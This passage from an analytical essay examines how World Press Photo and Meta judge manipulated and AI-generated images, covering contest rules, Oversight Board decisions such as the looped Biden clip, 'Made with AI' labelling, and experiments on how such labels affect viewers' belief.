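The burden would then shift from experts who look for fakes afterwards to photographers who document their work as they go. The plan is sensible but an odd fit with the slogan, because Campbell wants to judge pictures by their function, yet most of what he would collect is information about process. He also gives no test for deciding whether a particular darkened background goes too far. An editor with a perfect audit trail would know exactly how much the photographer had darkened it but would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

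### What the original file can and can't show

Starting with the 2014 contest, World Press Photo required an independent expert to examine every picture that reached the final round. The expert compared the entry with the RAW or unretouched file and reported the differences to the jury. Two analysts now do this work. According to World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?*, they view the pictures at full size, one image pixel to one screen pixel, because shrinking a picture to fit the screen can hide small alterations.

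Few newsrooms go this far. Campbell found that newsrooms mostly trusted their photographers and agencies and relied on editors to notice when something looked wrong. Agence France-Presse was the only organisation he found running forensic software in-house, though others hired outside experts for contentious pictures.

Without the original, an analyst has to look for traces of editing in the picture itself, such as repeated patches of pixels, signs that the file was compressed twice, or shadows that don't match the light. These tests can reliably show whether a file came straight from a camera. That is useful for checking a stranger's picture from social media, but much less so for a professional's, because nearly every published photograph has been through editing software. The same tool can brighten a face or hide a body, and no software can determine which changes were legitimate.

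Having the original makes additions and removals much easier to find. Bob Martin, a sports photographer who served on a 2015 jury, told the British Journal of Photography that some of the retouching that year was so good that only a comparison with the RAW files or negatives exposed it. Entrants who can't supply a RAW file may now send a JPEG straight from the camera, with at least three frames from before the picture and three from after it, so anyone faking the JPEG would have to fake those frames too. World Press Photo's *Verification process* sets similar terms for phones and film.

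Entrants who submit a RAW file don't have to include the neighbouring frames, and this may be a weak spot. Campbell describes a "recapture attack", in which someone displays an altered picture on a high-resolution monitor and photographs the screen. The resulting file is a genuine camera original, but an original file proves only what reached the sensor. Researchers were developing ways to detect this in 2014, and the contest has other defences, such as requiring proof that the entrant is a professional and fact-checking the winners.

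### The disqualifications of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the contest disqualified 8% of the entries that reached the last stage of judging. The rate was far higher in 2015, but reports differ on the figure. Poynter (2015) quotes a written statement by Lars Boering, World Press Photo's managing director, that the jury had rejected 22% of the entries in the penultimate round. Poynter notes that it corrected the percentage in its story. British Journal of Photography's *Image manipulation hits World Press Photo* attributes a figure of 20% to Boering and applies it to images rather than entries. Michele McNally, the jury chair, also spoke of "the 20 percent".

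The 20% figure is most likely a rounded or early version of the 22% figure, so 22% is the better one to use. A count of images could differ from a count of entries, because a story entry contains several pictures, but TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* also gives 20% and applies it to entries.

The rejections affected sports most. After the jury chose the first and second prizes for Sports Stories, no eligible entry was left for third.

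Each jury set its own standard, so a stricter jury could have raised the rate by itself, and the jump from 8% to 22% doesn't prove that photographers had become nearly three times as dishonest. Toning probably explains only a little of the jump, however. Poynter quotes McNally as saying that the vast majority of the rejected pictures were obvious deceptions, with material added or removed, which the 2009 rule had banned from the start.

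She also said that many of the photographers clearly didn't think they had done anything wrong. If so, the agreement Campbell had found among editors a few months earlier didn't extend to many photographers. Even the jurors disagreed about toning. McNally said that digital processing was not the same as the darkroom and that the rules were out of date, while Martin told the British Journal of Photography that "now Photoshop is our darkroom".

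World Press Photo sent the disqualified photographers the evidence against them but at first did not publish their names or examples of what they had done. The photographer Nina Berman objected in Columbia Journalism Review's *The problem with World Press Photo’s contest* (2015) that withholding these details left people unsure what was allowed. She wanted World Press Photo to stream its judging live, as another contest did.

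Berman was right about the confusion, because photographers learn what a rule about accepted standards means from decided cases, and they couldn't see these ones. Naming the excluded photographers would have been harsh, given what had happened to Contreras. As a decent compromise, World Press Photo now publishes videos that reproduce the kinds of edit that led to exclusions, using photographs that were not entered in the contest.

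A second scandal that year concerned staging rather than editing. The Italian photographer Giovanni Troilo had won first prize for "The Dark Heart of Europe", a series on the Belgian city of Charleroi, and critics accused him of staging scenes. A man shown having sex in a car turned out to be his cousin, and the mayor called the series a gross misrepresentation of the city. World Press Photo eventually withdrew the prize because Troilo had taken one of the pictures in Brussels and captioned it as Charleroi. Berman compared this to convicting Al Capone of tax evasion. A RAW comparison could not have shown whether Troilo had staged scenes, because a camera records staged and real scenes in the same way.

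### The code of late 2015

World Press Photo consulted photographers, editors and publishers for about five months and announced a new code of ethics and new contest rules in November 2015. Campbell, who helped write them, says his team deliberately avoided the words "truth", "objectivity" and "reality" in its public presentations and talked about accuracy and fairness instead. The code requires pictures to represent the scene accurately and fairly "so the audience is not misled".

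That is a statement about effect, but the main rule under it concerns process. It prohibits photographers from adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects in the frame, so Rudik would still have lost. Campbell explains in *Ethics for a 21st Century Photojournalism* that such a change may be materially small but is "always ethically significant".

The two positions are reasonably consistent, although this looks like a retreat from judging what images do. Campbell uses a picture's purpose to decide how strict the rules should be, and he wants strict rules for pictures that serve as evidence. Once the contest has decided that every entry is evidence, nobody needs to ask what each missing object meant.

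The new rules judged toning by the harm it does instead of by the industry's accepted standards. Changes in density, contrast, colour or saturation count as manipulation when they alter the content by obscuring or eliminating parts of the picture. The 2014 jury had already used that test to reject entries. To address staging and false captions, the organisers required detailed captions and had fact-checkers review them.

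World Press Photo disqualified 16% of 174 finalists, or about 28, in the first contest under the new rules, according to TIME. The rate was lower than in 2015 but twice that of 2014.

The current version is more specific. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, written for the 2026 contest, forbids photographers to remove shadows, reflected spots of light, small objects or marks on a person's body, or to copy material along the border to make a neat crop possible. It does allow them to crop out extraneous details. A photographer with a stray bag at the edge of the frame may therefore crop it out but may not clone over it, although either edit would hide it from viewers. This is probably because viewers make no assumptions about what lay outside the frame but assume that the space inside it was as it looks.

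The 2026 rules also forbid hue changes so large that the colours diverge from the originals. That should apply to the Luxor puddle, which no rule about objects had addressed. The *Time* cover of O.J. Simpson is harder to judge, because its shrunken identification numbers would probably count as distortion, but darkening a face breaks the toning rule only if it hides something.

Under World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures*, the organisation itself excludes any entry in which the analysts find added or removed content. If they find a questionable change in colour or tone, the global jury discusses the entry and decides. The jury therefore still judges toning, somewhat as it did under the 2009 arrangement, but no longer rules on additions and removals.

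### Generative AI and the "new information" test

Late in 2023 World Press Photo published its first rules on AI tools. It banned generated images and generative fill, in which software invents part of a picture, from its three main categories. It allowed generative AI in Open Format, a category for experimental work, if entrants declared its use and camera-made photographs remained the central part of the work. Past winners in that category had laid text and graphics over their photographs, and World Press Photo argued that limiting the tools used for the non-photographic parts would not be logical.

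Photographers were furious, and World Press Photo made matters worse by posting AI-generated images on Instagram and asking whether one could win. Capture's *World Press Photo contest backtracks on AI* quotes Daniel Etter, who wrote, "You just made my WPP award feel like a worthless piece of metal." Within days the organisation extended the ban to Open Format, citing its "long-standing values of accuracy and trustworthiness" (PetaPixel, *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash*, 2023). It dropped the Open Format category with the 2025 contest.

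Accuracy isn't a very convincing reason for that reversal, because a collage with a declared AI element need not mislead anyone. Etter objected that the exception showed no respect for photographers' work and the risks they take. That is a reason to care about process for its own sake, and a reasonable one for a contest that rewards photographers. But it has nothing to do with protecting the audience, and World Press Photo would have been clearer if it had said so.

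The 2026 rules treat tools and camera modes as follows:

| Tool or camera mode | Status | Reason in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images; generative fill | Automatic disqualification | Photographs must be made with a camera |
| AI enlargers, including Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI | Banned | They rely on generative models that introduce new information |
| Noise reduction; automatic levels, colour and contrast; selecting an object for local adjustment | Allowed to a limited extent, which the organisers and global jury decide | Acceptable if the tool causes no significant change to the whole image and neither adds nor removes information |
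| Phone pictures in HDR, portrait, creative lighting or panorama mode | Not eligible | None given |
| Multiple exposures; stitched panoramas | Not accepted | Only single frames qualify |

The general test in this list is whether a tool adds or removes information. AI tools that do neither are allowed, and painting in an object by hand breaks the rules just as generating one does. The ban on generated pictures may have changed little in practice, since The Phoblographer argued in 2023 that a generator couldn't supply the RAW file the contest already required.

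Enlarging software shows why the organisers sometimes ban specific tools anyway. If a photographer enlarges a small face in the background of a protest, the software may sharpen it into a plausible face that belongs to nobody who was there. Viewers can't spot that, and a jury would struggle to tell which details are real, so it's simpler to ban the tool. But the ban also applies to someone who only wanted crisper leaves in a large print.

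In Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026), Alvin Greis mainly argues that contests ban a technology when they ought to ban an alteration. He asks whether replacing a blue sky with a cloudy one would be any better if the photographer did it by hand. World Press Photo's rule on content forbids the replacement either way, so his complaint overlooks this contest's most important rule. Greis also warns that enforcement depends on luck when organisers investigate only the pictures that outsiders question. This warning, too, applies better to other contests, since World Press Photo requests original files for every entry that reaches the final stages.

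His criticism does fit the phone rule. HDR (high dynamic range) mode evens out bright and dark areas, usually by merging several exposures. Hansen got a similar effect from a single frame and kept his prize, so the contest can treat two similar-looking pictures differently. In *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, Glyn Dewis observes that a fair bit of ordinary, honest photography falls outside these limits. Dewis thinks the rule is about trust rather than technique. That may well be its purpose, but the rule itself is a list of techniques, so a photo of a bombing taken on a phone in HDR mode is ineligible, however accurate it is.

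"New information" is also a vague term. Camera software computes most of the colour in any digital photograph, and noise reduction replaces recorded values with estimates, so the test would exclude every entry if taken literally. The organisers presumably mean information beyond what photographers normally accept, but someone must still decide what that is, as the 2009 jury had to. The organisers acknowledge this by leaving the limits on noise reduction to the jury. Entries for the 2027 contest opened on 1 December 2026, and World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that generative fill and fully generated images are still prohibited.

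Greis adds that ordinary colour correction can falsify a picture without any AI, for example by changing the colouring that people use to identify an animal's species. The 2026 limit on hue would probably stop a photographer from turning a brown bird red, but the same rules let her convert the picture to black and white, which removes the bird's colour completely. Allowing this makes sense if the concern is deception rather than lost information, because anyone can see that a black-and-white photograph has no colour.

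## Meta's manipulated media policy and the altered Biden video

Meta can't ask for the original file behind everything people post on Facebook and Instagram, as World Press Photo can with a finalist's photo, so its reviewers usually have only the post to go on. In 2020 Meta introduced a manipulated media policy under which it removed a small class of AI-made videos. That policy was still in force in May 2023, when a Facebook user posted a crudely edited clip of President Biden. Another user eventually took the case to the Oversight Board. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

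### Four conditions and a seven-second clip

Under the policy, Meta removed a post only if it was a video that had been made or altered with AI, beyond adjustments to clarity or quality, and that showed a person saying words they never said. An average person also had to be likely to miss the edit and believe the video. Meta exempted parody and satire. The policy was a mixed rule because it required both a process (using AI) and an effect (misleading people about someone's words).

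Meta told the Oversight Board that it applied the last condition by looking for visible signs of editing, such as odd pixelation when a head turned or lips out of sync with the sound, and for captions that disclosed the use of AI. It assumed that impossible scenes, such as a person surfing on the moon, would not fool anyone.

The Biden clip used real footage from October 2022, when Biden voted in the midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed hers above her chest, where she told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. The seven-second edited version repeats the moment when his hand touches her chest, so that he seems to be groping her. The user who posted it added a song with a sexual lyric and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile".

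| Condition | The Biden clip |
|---|---|
| It is a video | Met |
| Somebody made or altered it with AI | Not met: the editor only looped ordinary footage |
| It shows someone saying words they did not say | Not met: it shows Biden touching someone, not speaking |
| An average person would probably miss the edit and be misled | Disputed: most of the Board thought the loop was obvious, but a minority thought it could mislead |

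On 5 February 2024, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up because it did not meet every condition for removal. Some members wanted it removed even under the existing rules. They thought that false video evidence of a serious crime was defamatory and damaged the election, and that a milder measure wouldn't prevent the harm.

The disagreement over the fourth condition exposed an ambiguity in the rule. A video can mislead people about whether it was edited or about what happened, and the Biden clip probably does only the second. The majority reasoned that anyone can see the footage jumping back and forth, so nobody will take it for an unedited recording. But a viewer can notice the loop and still believe that Biden groped his granddaughter. The majority accepted that the clip might mislead people about the event. Meta had also concluded that the edit distorted what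 happened, as it explained when the Oversight Board took the case.

### The Board's objections

The Board objected to basing a rule on how people create content, and it also found Meta's reasons for the rule unpersuasive. Meta said publicly that manipulated media could mislead and that discussion often fails to correct the false beliefs it creates, but Meta gave no evidence for the second claim. The Board, which follows the UN Human Rights Committee on free expression, held that preventing people from being misled is not by itself enough to justify restricting speech. Candidates regularly accuse each other of misleading the public, and satirists alter footage for a joke.

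A link to some further harm could justify a restriction. The Board's examples included invasion of privacy, incitement to violence, bullying, and misleading people about facts they need to vote. Meta already had rules against many of these. The Board wanted Meta to state the purpose of the manipulated media policy, not to expand it to cover more harms.

The Board also saw no reason to treat deepfakes differently from cheap fakes, which are made without AI. The experts it consulted and the public commenters agreed almost unanimously that the rule shouldn't depend on technique. Cheap fakes were more common at the time and not necessarily less misleading, and most phones could produce them. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, complained that the policy "lets other fake content off the hook". The Board relied on opinion and cited no measurements of how many people each kind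 of fake deceives. But it claimed only that a cheap fake can mislead as badly as a deepfake, and the looped clip is a fair example.

Dropping the AI condition alone would not have closed two other gaps in the policy, which did not cover audio or videos of people doing things they hadn't done. According to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media*, robocalls in January 2024 used an AI imitation of Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters that they didn't need to vote in the primary. If someone had posted that recording on Facebook as audio, the manipulated media policy would not have covered it, although Meta's separate rule on voter interference might have.

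The Board made three recommendations:

- Meta should extend the policy to audio, to content showing people doing things they did not do, and to content altered by any method.
- Meta should define in a single policy the harms it aims to prevent, beyond users being misled.
- Meta should stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule. It should instead label every identical copy as significantly altered and possibly misleading.

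The third recommendation follows the principle that a company should use the least restrictive measure that works. A label leaves the speech in place, and the Board thought removing the speech could lead to distrust and accusations of a cover-up.

Even with all three changes, Meta's policy would not have been based purely on effect. It would still have applied only to content that someone had created or altered, so it would not have covered a genuine video of one protest posted with a caption naming another. The Board made a good case for this kind of limit. Moderators are less likely to be biased when they ask whether someone altered a video, because they don't have to decide which side of a political argument is right. That is an argument for considering how content is made. The Board had just criticized Meta for doing so, but its real objection was to a rule that depended on whether AI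 was used.

The Board also left photographs out of its first recommendation. It feared that Meta would catch only a small portion of altered photographs, and that users would then trust the unlabelled ones. That concern is sensible, but Meta had given a similar practical reason for covering only speech.

### Is "could mislead" a harm?

Being misled is an effect, but how much it matters depends on what people do as a result. A rule against media that "could mislead" covers a fake clip of a senator playing the piano, which leaves viewers who believe it with little more than a false belief. It also covers a fake announcement that the polls have closed, which may keep viewers who believe it from voting.

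One could reply that deceiving people wrongs them even if no further harm follows. News agencies take roughly that view of their own photographs. But a platform is restricting other people's speech, and applying the principle consistently would require it to remove an enormous amount of political argument. The Board's third recommendation does call for labels on content that "may mislead", which is consistent only if a label hardly restricts speech.

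To apply the test, a moderator needs to know what the original footage showed and what an ordinary viewer would think the new version shows. Somebody can often find the original, but predicting what viewers will think involves much more guesswork. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) illustrates this difficulty. It concerns an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seems to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. Her lips don't quite match the sound.

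In Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the company judged that the video seemed intended as comedy and was unlikely to create a high risk of deception, so it needed no label. A majority of the Board thought it deserved Meta's strongest warning label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation. They reached these different conclusions about the same short clip, with as much time as they wanted to review it.

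A rule that also specifies a harm is easier to justify, but it can be harder to apply because the moderator has to predict what viewers will do as a result of the false belief.

### The case for the narrow rule

Meta wrote the policy when realistic AI-made content was rare and people worried mostly about video. It told the Oversight Board that videos of people speaking had seemed the most misleading kind of manipulated media and the easiest to detect reliably. Removal is also a severe penalty, and a narrow rule gives moderators fewer chances to impose it wrongly.

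Meta also acted against cheap fakes. Independent fact-checkers could rate any misleading edited image, audio or video as "altered", however it was made. Meta then covered the post with a warning screen and showed it lower in users' feeds. Fact-checkers had already rated other posts containing the Biden clip. On this reading, Meta reserved removal for a new and poorly understood risk and used a milder remedy for the older ones.

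The Board answered that the milder remedy reached too little content. The post in the case had fewer than 30 views, so it stayed low in the fact-checkers' queue, which the Board thought was reasonable. But the fact-checkers had rated the video and caption together in the other posts, so Meta did not apply those ratings to the same video with a new caption. Fact-checkers' capacity also varies between languages and countries. Whatever the merits in 2020 of a policy that covered only speech, people had much better tools for faking actions by 2024.

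The Board also said the rule was not easy to apply, because nobody could reliably distinguish AI-made content at platform scale from authentic content or content altered in other ways. If that's right, moderators can't reliably tell which videos the AI condition covers. But the same difficulty affects the Board's proposal, since somebody has to tell altered videos from authentic ones before Meta can label them.

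Meta's defence has weakened since then. In January 2025 it announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, and it now relies there on Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. Fact-checking had made the narrow rule look reasonable, but cheap fakes in the United States no longer receive it.

### What Meta changed in 2024

Meta replied to the Oversight Board on 5 April 2024, marking all three recommendations "Implementing in Full" and agreeing that the old rule was too narrow. It had consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries and surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries, of whom 82% favoured warning labels on AI content that showed people saying things they hadn't said.

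From July 2024, Meta would no longer remove videos solely under its manipulated media policy. It would still remove videos that broke other rules, such as those against voter interference, bullying or incitement, whether a person or an AI had made them. Meta replaced removal under the manipulated media policy with two kinds of label. A "Made with AI" label would tell users how a post was made. A more prominent label would go on realistic content digitally created or altered by any method, if it created "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter.

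The more prominent label largely satisfies the first recommendation and even covers photographs. Meta did much less on the second. It moved the policy into its general misinformation rules and treated the recommendation as fulfilled, but the new wording still describes deception, now limited to matters of public importance. Meta doesn't specify there whether it is protecting votes, reputations or public safety. On the third recommendation, Meta gave up removal but did not label every identical copy.

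### Rule or enforcement? The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The Board found that last failure, which was one of enforcement, in a 2025 case about an alleged audio recording of a call to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan. It called Meta's uneven labelling "incoherent and unjustifiable". Tech Edition's *Meta slammed by Oversight Board for ‘incoherent’ handling of AI-manipulated content* quotes the Board's complaint that Meta did not automatically label every instance of the same altered media. Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'* adds that the Board couldn't see why a leading AI company relied on media outlets and outside partners to spot likely fakes.

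Enforcement was also the main fault in a June 2025 case about an AI-made video that showed the footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game he had nothing to do with. According to BOOM's *Oversight Board Slams Meta For Letting Celebrity Deepfakes Slip Through*, Meta had removed the advertisement version but left the ordinary post up. The Board overturned the decision to leave the post up and also asked for stronger policies.

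The Oversight Board's November 2025 decision, *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, concerns another cheap fake. Somebody had added chants of "Duterte", a Philippine patriotic song and the word "Netherland" to real footage of a protest in Serbia, to make it look like a rally for the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte after his arrest. The original post drew about 100,000 views. The Board agreed that Meta should leave the video up but thought it needed a "High-Risk" label, the more prominent of the two introduced in 2024. The added sound and text counted as a digital alteration, so the new rule applied to a fake that the 2020 policy would not have covered.

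Meta hadn't applied the label because nobody had escalated the post to its in-house policy teams, the only ones that can apply it. Meta also reserved the label for content posted close to a "critical event", and said the Philippine elections were two months away. The Board thought the arrest of a former head of state was itself a critical event, and pointed out that Meta's public rules didn't mention this condition. The fault was therefore mostly in enforcement, but partly in a published rule that looked broader than the one Meta applied. When the Board asked Meta to explain the labels and what counts as a critical event, Meta classed the request as "Work Meta Already Does".

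Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* found it unclear why such a deceptive video should stay up at all. The Board argues that a label interferes less with speech than removal, but this label does rather little. It warns people who try to reshare the post but doesn't reduce the post's distribution, unlike a "false" rating from fact-checkers, which leads Meta to show a post to fewer people.

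The weakness was more obvious in March 2026, when the Oversight Board decided a case about an AI-made video of ruined buildings in Haifa during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that the video had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, but no human at Meta looked at it until after the Board had selected the case. Meta's policy teams then decided it was too late for a label to matter.

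The Board overturned the decision to leave the video unlabelled, and found fault with both the rule and its enforcement. Meta could detect AI automatically only in still images, so for video it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI. The strongest labels depended on specialists who saw few posts. This is probably partly a result of basing a rule on effects, since automated systems and hurried reviewers can't easily judge public importance and timing. The Board wanted Meta to apply these labels far more often, and to make it clearer how automated systems should refer posts to the people who decide.

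The Oversight Board also asked for a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, which seems to contradict its 2024 decision. These rules would cover labels, users' disclosure of AI use, and records of where a file came from. The Board reasoned that much AI content isn't deceptive, so rules for telling users how content was made shouldn't sit among the rules on misinformation. The two positions are compatible if the separate rules only inform people. The Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* repeats that neither AI generation nor misleading content is sufficient reason to restrict expression. But some members now wanted Meta to show high-risk AI content to fewer people during armed conflicts, which does restrict speech.

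The threshold for the strongest labels was also at issue in a case about the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, argued for a label whenever content carries a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. The Board never ruled on the point. The user deleted the post, and the case lapsed in May 2026 (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

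The Board blamed the rules more directly in its next cases. In a June 2026 decision, *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, the Oversight Board asked Meta to treat AI-made sexualized impersonation as a sign that the person didn't consent. In September it ordered Meta to remove two more videos. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine recommendations across the two cases.

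One was the video of the Scottish councillor, which the majority ordered removed as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. Leaving it up had been an error in applying an existing rule about what content does, though a minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and not refugees. For the deception alone, the majority would have left the video up with a label. It said this remedy was weak because of the rule on deception, and asked for wider use of high-risk labels and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content.

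The other video altered a news interview with a young Muslim health campaigner so that she appeared to give diet advice while eating junk food. Meta explained in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults doesn't cover fabricated conduct. If Meta read its ban correctly, the rule itself was at fault, because it had much the same gap as the 2020 policy.

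The most recent case, from December 2026, concerned an AI-made video of a Buddhist monk asking for "warmth, love and prayers" on a real peace march. Its caption linked to a page selling subscriptions. In the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), a majority agreed that the post did not break the rules on charity fraud, partly because the account disclosed that it used AI. The Board found that Meta had failed to enforce its rules by not adding its ordinary AI label. It also faulted the rules themselves, because users can't tell when Meta will apply a label and because reviewers were still treating "urgency" as a sign of fraud, which Meta hadn't made public. A minority would have removed the video, since viewers had to click through to the creator's profile and subscription page to learn that the monk wasn't real.

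## Labels that say how content was made and labels that warn it may mislead

Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts in May 2024, two months before it stopped removing videos solely for being manipulated. The label described how content was made, and Meta also decided where to apply it on that basis, labeling harmless and harmful pictures alike. Photographers were among the first to complain.

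### "Made with AI" and a speck of dust

Meta relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, and on metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture. Under one metadata standard, C2PA, editing software adds a signed record of the tools used to the file. Another, from the news industry's standards body IPTC, has a field called Digital Source Type. IPTC recommends a specific value for images generated by a trained model, and Meta's own image generator uses that value.

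Instagram put a "Made with AI" label on photographer Peter Yan's picture of Mount Fuji after he used a generative tool in Photoshop to remove a rubbish bin, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). PetaPixel removed a tiny speck from another photograph with Photoshop's Generative Fill, and Instagram gave it the same label. When PetaPixel removed the speck with the Clone Stamp, the Spot Healing Brush or Content-Aware Fill instead, the picture looked the same but got no label.

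PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reports a longer round of tests with stranger results. Instagram labelled a photograph shot on 35mm film because the photographer had cleaned up one blemish with Generative Fill. But it didn't label pictures edited with Photoshop's Sky Replacement, or with Super Resolution, the enlarging tool that World Press Photo now bans. Lightroom's Generative Remove could erase a lamppost without triggering the label, although it runs on the same Adobe technology as Generative Fill. PetaPixel attributed this to the tool not yet adding a C2PA record, which Adobe said it would do once the tool left early access. Pictures from an online version of the image generator Stable Diffusion also went unlabelled, as did a screenshot of a picture from Meta's own generator with Meta's watermark still visible.

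Meta's label flagged a photo edited to remove a speck of dust but missed wholly generated pictures, partly because Meta couldn't observe how an image was made. It could detect only whether software had left a record, and honest photographers using mainstream software were more likely to leave one than someone who had taken a screenshot.

"Made with AI" sounds like a description of a whole picture, although the label on the film photograph was arguably accurate, since AI had produced a few of the pixels. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes Meta's update of 1 July 2024, in which the company admitted that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". Meta said that retouching tools had left the same industry signals as other uses of AI, and it changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for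 details.

That changed the label's wording but not what triggers it. PetaPixel objected that the new label would still punish Photoshop users more than people who generated whole images. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, wanted platforms to reserve any "made with AI" label for wholly generated images and to let viewers look up the editing history of the rest. Adobe has an obvious interest in this, but its proposal is a sensible answer to the dust problem. It works less well when someone adds a gun to a real photograph of a protest.

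Meta has since moved some way towards Adobe's position. According to its help page in 2026, Meta shows "AI info" directly on a post when the file's signals indicate that AI created the content. If they indicate only that AI modified it, viewers have to open a menu to see the label. The photographer with the speck of dust therefore avoids a label on the post itself. But adding a gun is also a modification, so that label would presumably be in the menu too, unless Meta applied its separate high-risk label. Meta also requires users to label realistic video and audio but exempts images, so whether a still picture is labelled depends almost entirely on its metadata.

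Besides accuracy, creators worry about how viewers will react to a label. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed*, who made finance and economics posts, used generative fill to fit magazine pictures to a layout. The creator considered the edits minor and hadn't disclosed them, expecting that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past it. Whether that fear is justified depends on how viewers interpret such labels, which several research teams have tested.

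### Two experiments on misleading images

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. One post implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism, and another that Donald Trump had confronted police officers as they arrested him. Participants first rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. After some unrelated tasks to take their minds off the label, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

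The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and 14 posts. A control group saw no label, and the others saw one of four:

- "AI-Generated", for media generated using artificial intelligence
- "Artificial", for content that somebody had edited or digitally altered
- "Manipulated", for media that somebody had altered, manipulated or fabricated
- "False", for media that independent fact-checkers had reviewed

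The effects of the labels were modest. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.27 to about the 39th. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the one between "AI-Generated" and "False" wasn't, so the experiment doesn't establish that a fact-checker's verdict lowers belief more than a statement that the content is AI-generated.

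The label "manipulated" is also hard to classify because it describes a process but people associate it with deception. Its larger effect may come from that implied accusation.

The second experiment, in December 2023, separated the two kinds of information more cleanly. Its 4,356 participants saw posts from a set of 29, and the labels followed a 3 by 2 design. A label could say that the image was "edited or digitally altered", say that it was "generated using artificial intelligence", or say nothing about process. Each of these options came with or without a warning that the image "could mislead people". The control group saw posts with neither kind of information, and so no label. The table shows the change in belief compared with the control group, in standard deviations. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages and interactions that Wittenberg and colleagues published.

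| Statement about process | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (control) | about −0.21 |
| Edited or digitally altered | about −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI | about −0.23 | −0.34 |

Labels that combined the AI statement with the warning lowered belief the most, by 0.34. If the separate effects of the statement and the warning had added up, the fall would have been about 0.44, but the difference is within the margin of error. Participants also rated the credibility of the image itself, and there the shortfall was larger and statistically significant. A likely explanation is that many people had already concluded from the AI statement that the content might mislead.

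The participants' own ratings of the labels show a similar pattern. In the second experiment, they rated the "AI-Generated" label more helpful than the "Misleading" label for judging whether content was true or false, even though only the "Misleading" label was about that. But in the first experiment, "AI-Generated" was rated the least helpful of the four labels on this question. Perhaps "could mislead people" is too vague to help as much as the blunter "False".

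The plain AI label changed people's stated willingness to share by only −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce sharing and liking. In the second experiment, the effects on engagement were smaller, and many were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the evidence that harm-based labels discourage sharing comes mainly from the first. Sharing doesn't necessarily follow belief, since people may pass on a picture of Biden as a Buddhist as a joke.

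These findings all come from survey participants saying what they would do about a single post. Some admitted they hadn't noticed the label at first, and people scrolling through a real feed would probably miss it more often.

The larger limitation for choosing between process and effect is that every image in the experiments was both AI-made and misleading. Doubt was always the right response, so any label that produced doubt looked like a success. The experiments can't show how an "AI-Generated" label affects people's response to an honest illustration or to Yan's photograph of Mount Fuji.

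### True claims with AI images, false claims with real ones

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 simulated news posts to 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026). Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones. In each set, six posts made a true claim and six made a false one. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

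A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw a faulty system that mislabelled a third of the posts. The researchers wanted to know whether labels would make people think harder about every post or whether people would just read the label as a verdict. Comparing the two groups that saw labels with the control group gave these results:

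| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | Fewer people believed it, so judgments got worse | Fewer people believed it, so judgments got better |
| Human-made image | No clear change | More people believed it, so judgments got worse |

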